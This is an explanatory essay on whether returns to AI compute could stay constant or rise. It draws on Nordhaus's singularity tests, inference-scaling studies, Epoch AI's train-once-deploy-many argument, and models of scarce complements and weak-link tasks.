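Both assumptions exaggerate the growth in spending, so the true exponent was probably lower. Even 0.35 includes the effects of general economic growth and of every new use people found for computers over six decades. If a computation had kept its 1940s price, a year's work by one median machine of the early 2000s would have cost $155 trillion, about fourteen times American GDP in 2002.

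### How strongly buyers responded to price

The price elasticity of demand, ε, should measure only the response to price. Nordhaus compared changes in each asset's share of the private capital stock with changes in its relative price. This gives an elasticity of substitution between that asset and other capital, not an estimate from a demand curve, but it is close to ε for an asset with a small share. A value above 1 means the share rose as the price fell. The table also shows the implied α for revenue, 1 − 1/ε.

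| | ε, computers | α, computers | ε, software | α, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1989 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 2.65 | 0.62 |
| 1989–2000 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 3.64 | 0.73 |
| 2000–2015 | 0.60 | below 0 | 1.25 | 0.20 |

An α below zero means that adding computers reduced computers' share of the total value of capital. The same method gives an ε of about 1.2 for consumers' information equipment between 1990 and 2012. Nordhaus also cites a 1997 study by Dewan and Min, who estimated a production function and found an elasticity slightly above 1, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

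This method attributes every change in spending to price, so its results can be badly wrong. The price of consumer internet services fell by 5.4 percent a year between 1990 and 2012, while their share of spending rose by 24.7 percent a year. That would imply an ε of 5.6, but spending rose mainly because a new service was spreading. Photographic equipment got cheaper and lost share, which under this method would imply that people buy fewer cameras when prices fall. New uses probably raised spending on computers too, so the response to price alone was probably weaker than the early figures suggest.

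Nordhaus's price series for computation falls much faster than official computer prices. If the true price also fell faster than official prices, a given rise in spending share implies an ε closer to 1.

The software figures may be more relevant to AI, because customers buy AI as a service rather than as hardware. They are also the most favourable to the AK assumption, although even the highest implied α, 0.73, is well below 1. However, they measure the value of a unit of software, not of the computation that runs it. They may also be too high, since Coyle and Hampton cite research arguing that official statistics understate how fast quality-adjusted software prices fall.

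### Nordhaus's tests for a takeoff

In the record so far, information technology is one input among many. In his 2017 paper, Nordhaus asked under what conditions it could come to dominate production and make growth accelerate without limit, which he calls a singularity. His model has two inputs, labour and a stock of information capital that keeps improving:

Y = F(AK, L)

L stands for labour and every other slow-growing input, and AK is the capital stock, K, multiplied by its efficiency, A. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If σ is below 1, cheap information capital earns a shrinking share of income, and growth in output per person eventually stops. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 percent. Output then approaches a constant multiple of AK, and growth accelerates because A keeps rising.

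In competitive markets, capital's share of income equals the output elasticity of capital. Nordhaus's production function implies

capital's share ÷ labour's share ∝ (AK/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

With σ = 1.25, the exponent is 0.2. If capital receives 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent, the ratio of capital's share to labour's is two thirds. For capital's share to reach 80 percent, that ratio must rise sixfold to 4, which requires effective capital per worker to grow by a factor of 6^5, or about 7,800. In Nordhaus's simulation with σ = 1.25, constant labour and capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth exploded after about 70 years. Wages also rose rapidly, even as labour's share of income shrank towards zero.

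Consumers could also speed up growth by shifting their spending to products that get cheaper quickly. In Nordhaus's model this can raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving sector, so it cannot cause a singularity. In American data from 1929 to 2012, the products that became cheaper fastest instead lost a little of their share of spending.

Nordhaus then tested six predictions of the accelerating case on American data. He defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which his simulation reached when capital's share passed 80 percent.

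| Prediction | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Estimates for 1948–2014 run from 0.66 to 1.12, depending on method | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose about 0.47 percentage points a year after 2000 | Passed, but singularity about 100 years away |
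| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly from 1960 to 2012 | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software's share rose from 0.7 to 1.6 percent between 1990 and 2012, while computers' share fell | Passed, but singularity over 100 years away |
| Unmeasured gains in information technology appear as fast productivity growth in other industries | Only computers and electronics stood out, at 7.6 percent a year in 1987–2014 | Failed |

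Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and published the study in an economics journal under the same title (Nordhaus 2021). Robin Hanson had discussed an earlier draft in *Failed Singularity Model*. He emphasised that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign, and added that the best estimates put σ below 1. He noted that other economic models of a singularity are possible, but thought this one set a good standard, and asked whether anyone had a simple model that fitted the data better.

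The tests are good evidence that information technology had not started an economic takeoff by about 2015, but much weaker evidence about the following decades. Even in Nordhaus's simulation, growth took about 70 years to explode, so slow growth early on does not rule out a later takeoff. His dates for the two successful tests assume that past trends continue, but his model predicts acceleration. He also sees no reason why σ should stay constant over time, and a machine that could do most of a worker's job would be the kind of change that raises it.

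How fast capital improves matters just as much. Nordhaus assumed 10 percent a year. At the rates quoted earlier for AI, 3.3-fold a year for the number of chips and 2.5-fold for algorithmic efficiency, effective AI compute grows about eightfold a year. If AI compute starts with 1 percent of income and every other input stays constant, its share would reach 80 percent in about 14 years with σ = 1.25 and in about 31 years with σ = 1.1. With σ below 1, it would never reach 80 percent. Such growth may not last that long, but the calculation shows that Nordhaus's horizon of a century results from slow improvement as well as limited substitution.

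### Does the record apply to machines that replace workers?

Earlier computers did narrow tasks and needed people to choose the problem, enter the data and act on the answer. A second computer on a bookkeeper's desk is worth little if the bookkeeper is already busy. Coyle and Hampton conclude that firms' lack of the skills, organisation and other investment needed to use computing power held productivity back, rather than a lack of computing power. If AI could supply some of these, the value of additional compute might fall more slowly than it did in the past.

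Nordhaus also distinguishes machines that help workers from machines that replace them. Reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot. Going from one pilot to none means the number of pilots no longer limits output. In his model, fuller replacement means a higher σ, and his data contain few examples of it.

Arithmetic is one example. In the nineteenth century, lightning calculators, people who could add several columns of figures at once, were rare and well paid. In 1909 the adding-machine company Burroughs reported that a clerk with one of its machines could add a column six times as fast as by hand. Machines later took over the work completely, and demand for lightning calculators disappeared. The value of an addition fell from the wage of the person who used to do it towards the cost of the machine, and kept falling as machines improved.

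The value of a computation fell even as computers moved from adding up ledgers to calculating the paths of shells, forecasting weather, producing medical images and sending email. The spending figures already include these uses. Supporters of the AK assumption can argue that arithmetic is only one task, while a general AI could move to another whenever the value of its current work fell. But for AI to keep the value of a computation from falling, valuable new uses would have to appear much faster relative to the supply of compute than they did before.

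AI that could do most jobs would compete for much more money than computers ever did. Spending on information technology was about 11 percent of GDP in 2002, whereas labour still received well over half of American income in Nordhaus's data. But even if AI's owners captured every wage, spending on computing would rise only several-fold, while the supply of computation has grown by many orders of magnitude. After that, revenue could keep pace with compute only if the economy grew as fast as compute.

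Whether a computation can keep its value as computers multiply depends partly on how far computation can overcome physical shortages. A reader of Hanson's post argued that it might if faster computing kept revealing better ways to use materials and energy. If people used computing mainly to compete for fixed prizes, the value of a calculation could fall by more than half each year. Computers have been used for both purposes, such as designing more efficient engines and helping traders react a moment before their rivals.

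## Three uses for extra compute: more tasks, longer thinking, better models

How owners use extra AI compute partly determines whether it loses value the way earlier computing did. They can run more copies of a model on more tasks, let the model work longer on each task, or train a better model. Returns differ so much between these uses that no single α describes them all.

### More copies of the same model

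A trained model is a file of numbers, and a company can load it onto as many chips as it owns. If 1,000 copies review 10,000 contracts a day, 2,000 copies on twice as many chips review 20,000. The new copies need no training and work as well as the old ones. The amount of work done therefore rises in proportion to compute, so α is 1 for this measure of output.

The value of the work doubles only if reviewing the second 10,000 contracts is worth as much as reviewing the first 10,000. The argument for constant returns therefore holds only until the extra copies run out of equally valuable tasks and have to take on less valuable ones.

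The number of copies can also grow faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents, AI systems that use tools and work through many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This efficiency gain would have helped a small stock of chips as much as a large one.

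### Longer thinking on each task

A model can spend more computation on a task by writing out longer reasoning, testing its answer and trying again. Researchers usually measure this computation in tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular gave models unusually large token budgets for cybersecurity tasks. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

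A fixed gain per doubling means the success rate rises with the logarithm of compute. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. Success rises sixfold for 25 times the tokens, an average elasticity of about 0.56 (ln 6 ÷ ln 25). The elasticity falls as tokens increase, because each doubling adds the same amount to a higher success rate. This is hard to see when charts put compute on a logarithmic axis, as they often do. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that a straight line on such a chart means costs must grow exponentially to keep progress constant.

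In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested whether other kinds of work respond the same way. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The last column of the table converts their results to the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → larger budget | Gain, percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
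|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising token budgets above their usual level would improve scores little on either software benchmark. But the TerminalBench budget rose by only about a third, and the gain per tenfold increase in budget was close to that on FrontierMath. All six models' TerminalBench scores were still rising at the largest budget. On HealthBench, extra tokens produced almost no improvement.

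These averages are rough because the FrontierMath sample had 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, which customers usually can't do. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

A logarithm describes the middle of the curve fairly well, but not its ends. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* traces the smooth overall trend to S-shaped curves on single tasks. A model makes no progress on a task until it has used enough tokens, then its success rate rises quickly and levels off. Averaging over many tasks with different thresholds gives a nearly straight line. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, followed agents for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. Against the logarithm of time, an S-curve fitted the average score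 with a typical error of 0.39 points, compared with 0.72 for a straight line. The S-curve has one more adjustable number, which helps it fit, and time is only a proxy for compute. Still, a curve that levels off departs further from the AK assumption than a logarithm, which keeps rising.

Agents also slow down compared with simply solving the problem several times from scratch and keeping the best answer. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared the two using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If one group makes n independent attempts and another makes m, every attempt has the same chance of being the best, so the odds that the best one comes from the first group are n to m. On the Elo scale, odds of ten to one equal 400 points, so ten times as many attempts always add 400 points.

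Liu and colleagues ran four agents on 14 open-ended problems with up to 100 million tokens each. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but all four were gaining less than that at the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, three parallel sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, enough to win about 82 percent of comparisons. They also beat ten short sessions.

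Elo measures how often one answer beats another, not how much better it is. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, where an improvement from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record. A mathematician might value that improvement highly even if it made no difference to a company packing boxes.

Longer thinking also leaves less compute for other tasks, as GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes. At AISI's illustrative success rates, a company with 50 billion tokens could solve about 300 tasks by giving 1,000 tasks 50 million tokens each, or about 1,250 by giving 25,000 tasks 2 million tokens each. If the tasks are equally valuable, the second option produces about four times as much value. Longer thinking becomes the better use when few tasks of similar value are left, or when one hard task is worth far more than the rest.

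### Better models

Training on more compute makes a model better at predicting text. Researchers measure its remaining error as a loss, and scaling laws describe how the loss falls. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, use a law from Hoffmann and colleagues that can be written as

L = L₀ + uN^(−a) + vD^(−b)

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, L₀ is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in N removes a fixed fraction of the error due to the model's size, and each tenfold increase in D removes a fixed fraction of the error due to limited text. The improvements are predictable but get smaller in absolute terms.

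CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described the pattern in dollars for an older model that writes programs. Spending $10 million on compute gave a pass rate of about 65 percent, and $100 million gave 75 percent. The projected rate was only 80 percent for $1 billion and 90 percent for $1 trillion. Actual pass rates had already exceeded these figures because people found better ways to use existing models. CSET also noted that a small improvement may give a model a valuable new ability.

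A small gain in reliability per step can greatly improve success on tasks with many steps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a task as a chain of steps that fail independently, where any failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then the chance of success per step raised to the power of the number of steps. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) calculates that raising reliability from 80 to 95 percent per step lifts success on a six-step task from 26 to 74 percent. On a task with 100 steps, going from 99 to 99.9 percent per step raises success from 37 to 90 percent. The gain is smaller if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes, since one failure then does less damage.

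A better model adds little when something else limits the result. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and found that ten times as much training compute cut the time people needed for a task by 6.3 percent. That is about 6.7 percent more tasks per hour, an elasticity of only 0.03. Models trained with more compute gave better answers, but the work people produced with them was no better. An earlier experiment on translators, reported under the same title (Merali, 2024), found that a tenfold increase raised earnings per minute by 16.1 percent, an elasticity of about 0.06. Both figures measure what one person achieves with a chatbot, so they may greatly understate the value of a better model that works alone.

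### Train once, deploy many

The strongest argument for high returns comes from using extra compute for training and for copies at the same time. Epoch AI starts from the fact that a company has to train a model only once, however many copies it runs. Let T be the compute that trains the model and I the compute that runs it. The first assumption is that output is proportional to I, as in the case of more copies:

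f(T, I) = g(T) × I

Here g(T) is the output of one unit of inference compute, and it rises as training improves the model. The second assumption is that training and inference can replace each other at a constant rate. A company can divide its training compute by any number x and still get the same output if it multiplies its inference compute by x^c:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

If x equals T, the right-hand side is f(1, I × T^c), which equals g(1) × I × T^c by the first assumption. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c. Doubling both kinds of compute then multiplies output by 2 × 2^c, so α is 1 + c, which is more than 1 for any positive c.

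Epoch AI's numerical example has c = 1. Amounts of compute are in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Training | Inference | Total compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model D uses twice as much compute as model A and produces four times as much output, because there are twice as many copies and each unit of inference compute does twice as much work. If such an economy could also make its own chips, each doubling of T would multiply the growth rate of the chip stock by 2^c, so growth would accelerate.

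In practice, training compute (T) and inference compute (I) can replace each other only within limits. The argument still holds if the exchange works for some range of ratios between them. Getting from model A to model D with c = 1 requires only that model D's output equal that of a model with one unit of training and four of inference, so the exchange has to work only for ratios of T to I between one quarter and one. The next doubling again starts from equal amounts of T and I, so it needs the same range.

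But returns cannot stay above 1 forever. If they did, output per FLOP would keep rising until a token took less than about one FLOP to produce, which Epoch AI considers impossible. On any given task, the model also hardly improves beyond a certain level of training. Epoch AI therefore claims increasing returns only for some number of doublings.

The size of c is uncertain. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that training with a tenth of the compute requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute per task, which puts c between 1 and 2. They also found that, for most tasks, cutting inference compute to a tenth requires 10 to 100 times as much training compute, which puts c between 0.5 and 1. A company that trains ever larger models makes the second trade, so α would be between 1.5 and 2. A single technique for trading one kind of compute for the other usually works over a factor of about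 ten, and combinations of techniques work over a factor of a hundred to a thousand.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent comparison on a set of difficult science questions. Models with a given amount of training needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70 percent, and models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two figures differ by a factor of 14. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that the compute for a single answer grows with the square root of training compute, so each token from the larger model would take about 3.2 times as much compute. The saving in compute is then only about 4.5-fold, which makes c about 0.66. This is one comparison on one test, but it suggests that c = 1 in Epoch AI's example is on the high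 side.

For some tasks, longer thinking can't replace a better model. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older models could not and by succeeding more reliably. Gains from using fewer tokens were less consistent. A model that can't do a task will usually still fail when given more tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) predicts that extra inference compute will help most when a model is competent at a task but has not yet mastered it. For tasks that earlier models could not do, training creates output where there was none, and the formula with a constant c does not apply.

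Epoch AI's result also holds only if the new compute improves a model that all the copies share. If a second company buys the extra chips and trains its own model of the same size, the industry has twice the compute but only twice the output.

Epoch AI holds prices constant, so f measures work done. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, revenue is proportional to work raised to the power 1 − 1/ε, and the α for revenue becomes

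α = (1 + c) × (1 − 1/ε)

This equals 1 when ε is (1 + c)/c, which is 2 if c is 1 and 3 if c is 0.5. Nordhaus's estimates of ε for software ran from 1.25 to 3.64, a range that includes both values. Revenue per unit of compute could therefore stay constant for a while if training keeps improving the models and the software estimates apply reasonably well to AI.

### Spending as a share of value

Even without a curve of success against compute, we can estimate returns from how much buyers spend and how much value they receive. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, considers a company that spends X dollars on an agent and gets work worth V = f(X). The company chooses X to make V − X as large as possible. At the best level, one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of value, so the slope f′(X) is 1. The elasticity of value with respect to spending is by definition

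elasticity = f′(X) × X ÷ V

With f′(X) = 1, this becomes

elasticity = X ÷ V

A company that spends $10 to get work worth $40 has an elasticity of 0.25, so spending 1 percent more would increase the value by 0.25 percent. At a fixed price of compute, this elasticity is the α for value.

An α of 1 would therefore mean that compute costs absorb all the value. If every dollar of compute returned two dollars, however much a company bought, the company would keep buying until a dollar returned only a dollar, either because competition for chips had raised their price or because the extra work had lowered the value of further tasks. With constant returns, the average dollar would then also return a dollar, so the buyer would gain nothing. Chip owners would receive all the value, as they do in the AK model, where compute is the only input.

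By this test, current elasticities look low. Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate of AI's value to American users in 2024 was about 14 times the American revenue of the four companies it was compared with, which would put the elasticity near 0.07. This ratio is a weak guide, because people who pay a flat subscription or nothing don't decide whether each extra dollar of compute is worth spending. The formula also assumes that buyers can get as much compute as they want. If a shortage stopped them when another dollar of compute would still return three dollars of value, the elasticity would be three times the ratio of spending to value.

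Cunningham expects agents to have low elasticities because they tend to do a task cheaply or not at all. HealthBench fits this description, but AISI's cybersecurity tasks do not, because success on them kept rising as budgets grew large. If he is right, spending on agents could stay small even if their work is very valuable.

AISI's figures also allow a calculation for a single task. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, or 20 cents per million tokens if every run used its full budget. A logarithmic curve through the two illustrative success rates is

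success rate = 0.05 + 0.078 × ln(X ÷ $0.40)

Suppose a company would pay W dollars for a solution. If it has spent X dollars, one more dollar adds 0.078 × W ÷ X dollars to the expected value. That gain equals one dollar when X is 0.078 × W, so the company should spend about 7.8 percent of what a solution is worth to it. The table shows the results for four values of W.

| Value of a solution | Best spending | Tokens | Success rate | Expected value | Elasticity (X ÷ V) |
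|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.35 | $0.57 | 2.9 million | 8% | $0.57 | 1.00 |
| $20 | $1.55 | 7.8 million | 16% | $3.11 | 0.50 |
| $129 | $10 | 50 million | 30% | $39 | 0.26 |
| $1,000 | $78 | 388 million | 46% | $459 | 0.17 |

The last row depends on the curve continuing well beyond 50 million tokens. AISI has seen the latest models improve with budgets above 100 million tokens, but the curve may flatten before 388 million.

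In the first row, the elasticity is 1, the company only breaks even, and the cost per success is at its lowest, $7.35. AISI and Irregular also found a budget that minimizes cost per success in their data, because small budgets rarely produce a solution and large ones add compute to runs that have already gone wrong. If a solution is worth less than $7.35, the company should not run the agent. If it is worth more, the company should use a larger budget, even though the elasticity there is below 1.

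The best amount to spend does not depend on the price of tokens. If the price halves, the company buys twice as many tokens and still spends 7.8 percent of W, so the price elasticity of demand for longer thinking on this task is exactly 1. The seller therefore earns no extra revenue from tasks that customers already give to agents. But the lower price reduces the break-even value from $7.35 to about $3.70, so the seller can earn more from tasks that were previously not worth attempting.

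## How scarce complements make extra compute worth less

An AI review of a lease is worth little until the tenant reads it and the landlord agrees to a change. AI can produce a hundred times as many reviews, but tenants won't have any more time to read them. Economists call inputs that depend on each other like this complements. Other complements to AI work include factories, electricity, laboratory experiments and people to check its results. If compute grows and its complements don't, each extra unit of AI work adds less value, even if customers still have plenty of problems to solve.

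### Output when one input stays fixed

The usual way to model this is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With AI work Q and one other input X at equal weights, it is

Y = (½Q^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As in Nordhaus's tests for a takeoff, σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(QX). In the table, Q, X and Y all equal 1 at the start, and X stays at 1 while AI work grows.

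| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for output | 2Q/(1 + Q) | √Q | (½√Q + ½)² |
| Output after a tenfold rise in AI work | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Output after a hundredfold rise | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Output per unit of AI work after a tenfold rise | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| α after a tenfold rise | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Limit as AI work keeps growing | Output approaches 2 | Output per unit approaches 0 | Output per unit approaches 0.25 |

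The output elasticity α starts at 0.5 in all three cases. With σ = 0.5, it falls to 0.09 after a tenfold rise. With σ = 2, it climbs towards 1 and the AK assumption becomes nearly true, but by then output per unit of AI work has fallen by almost three quarters.

Equal weights overstate AI's current role, since AI earns only a small share of the economy's income. If AI's weight were 10 percent, unlimited AI work would raise output by only 11 percent with σ = 0.5. With σ = 2, output could grow without limit, but the marginal output of AI work would fall by 90 percent before levelling off.

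All of these results depend on X staying fixed. With σ = 0.5, tripling X while AI work rises tenfold brings output to 4.6, which is more than σ = 2 gives with a fixed X. If both inputs rise tenfold, output rises tenfold whatever σ is. Owners of X have a strong reason to expand it. In the σ = 0.5 case, the tenfold rise in AI work makes an extra unit of X worth 3.3 times as much as before, and in a competitive market X's owners receive 91 percent of all income.

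### Physical production as the limit

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) applies the CES function to a whole economy with two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work that people can do remotely, and the physical sector covers work that requires a person or machine to be there. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although they take a lot of thought. AI can write better teaching materials, but a teacher still has to use them to teach the class.

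Each sector uses labour and its own kind of capital. Kording and Marinescu measure AI capital as hardware capacity multiplied by its rate of use and by algorithmic efficiency, which is close to AI work, Q. Once AI does every task in the intelligence sector, output in their model is

Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)Q^(θρ))^(1/ρ)

P is the output of the physical sector and τ is its weight. The exponent θ allows for diminishing returns within the intelligence sector. Their baseline has σ = 0.6 between the sectors and θ = 0.94, an estimate for professional services. They chose τ for illustration because such weights are hard to estimate.

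With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so the term containing Q approaches zero as AI work grows. Output therefore approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P, however fast AI improves. With equal weights and σ = 0.6, the limit is 2.8 times P. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. Nearly all of the effect comes from the value of σ and from holding P fixed. Diminishing returns within the intelligence sector contribute little, since a tenfold increase in AI capital still produces 8.7 times as much intelligence.

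In one of Kording and Marinescu's simulations, AI capital doubles every six months. Wages rise while AI takes over intelligence tasks and level off some time afterwards. But wages can keep rising without limit if the intelligence and physical sectors are substitutes. The result therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu took their value of 0.6 from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles the intelligence input.

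They also cite evidence that more intelligence has brought modest gains so far. Information technology added at most about 1 percentage point a year to growth at its peak, and Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time. Saturation, weak early tools or slow adoption would each explain these figures.

Kording and Marinescu expect physical capital to adjust in the longer run. American capital input grew 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, and at that rate it triples in about 33 years. At the rates quoted earlier for chips and algorithms, AI work would rise tenfold in about 13 months. Physical production would have to grow far faster than it has in the past to keep up. Robots could help, but they are getting cheaper much more slowly than AI. Kording and Marinescu cite figures in which the average price of an industrial robot falls from over $100,000 in 1995 to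 about $20,000 in 2025, with the decline slowing considerably.

### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti divide production into many tasks instead of two sectors. Either people or machines can do each task. The March 2026 version, which they call preliminary, treats every task as essential and sets σ between tasks at 0.3. The tasks that produce least are "weak links", because they limit total output however well the other tasks go.

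Suppose people at first do every task, with equal effort on each, and machines then take over a share β of the tasks and do them in unlimited quantity. If the displaced workers do nothing else, output rises by a factor of (1 − β)^(−σ/(1−σ)). If they spread evenly over the remaining tasks, it rises by a factor of (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)), which follows from Jones and Tonetti's formula for labour productivity. The results for σ = 0.3 are as follows.

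| Share of tasks that machines do | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Giving machines a wider range of tasks can bring huge gains, especially if people can do whatever work is left. But once there are plenty of machines for the tasks AI can already do, another chip adds almost nothing until AI learns a new task.

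Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in American history. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines kept improving at those tasks, productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. The estimate depends on how many tasks machines took over each year, which they measured by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this a "heroic measurement". They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

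Income data give a simpler test. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent despite enormous growth in computing power. Jones and Tonetti point out that σ below 1 predicts this decline. The decline also agrees with Nordhaus's finding that computers became a smaller share of the capital stock after 1990.

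Their forecasts vary greatly with the assumed speed of automation. If automation continues at the pace seen in the private business sector, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth keeps accelerating and incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of a weak link that still remains, which is that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people have to decide which matrix to invert.

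*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to their views on weak links. The timing of automation matters too. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner.

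### More code, slightly more software

Software is a good place to look for weak links because developers record each stage of their work. They save changes to their code in batches called commits. They then submit a group of commits as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the changes become part of the product. Finally, they publish a new version, called a release.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active on the same date a year earlier, when hidden use of AI was less likely. The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been without the tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while agents write and edit code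 themselves.

| | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete only | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Autocomplete and agents | 17.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

With all the tools, commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a chain of CES functions, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new effort. They fitted the chain to the autocomplete results and found σ of about 0.25. If output at one stage rises by a factor A and people put in the same effort as before, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

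(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Starting from 3.3 times as much code and applying the formula five times gives a 9.1 percent increase in releases, close to the 10 percent the researchers observed. Even unlimited code would increase releases by only 9.5 percent. Yet agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by a further 20 percent. They could exceed that limit because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving up the production chain as AI improves.

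The estimate of σ is rough because it assumes the same σ and weights at every stage and comes from the simplest tool. Demirer and colleagues also did not assign tools at random, so developers may have adopted them just as they became busier. As a check, they looked at people who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found that their commits rose by 23 percent. The 30 percent figure for releases also excludes any contribution from autonomous agents, which the researchers could not isolate in the data.

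People don't necessarily use more software when more is produced. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four large app marketplaces and found that most of them have had more new apps since mid-2025, but that total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't increased. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may lack the time to find and try them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

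Code review shows how a company can get around a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, the paper attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI, though developers chose when to adopt it.

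The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that undid earlier changes did not rise, and the rate of follow-up fixes showed no sign of a drop in quality. Within a year, the company had automated part of code review, a scarce complement, without an obvious loss. These measures could still miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

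Human review also remained a constraint. AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to being merged into the product's code, although they did not go through more rounds of revision. Other projects may need more rounds, since *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code.

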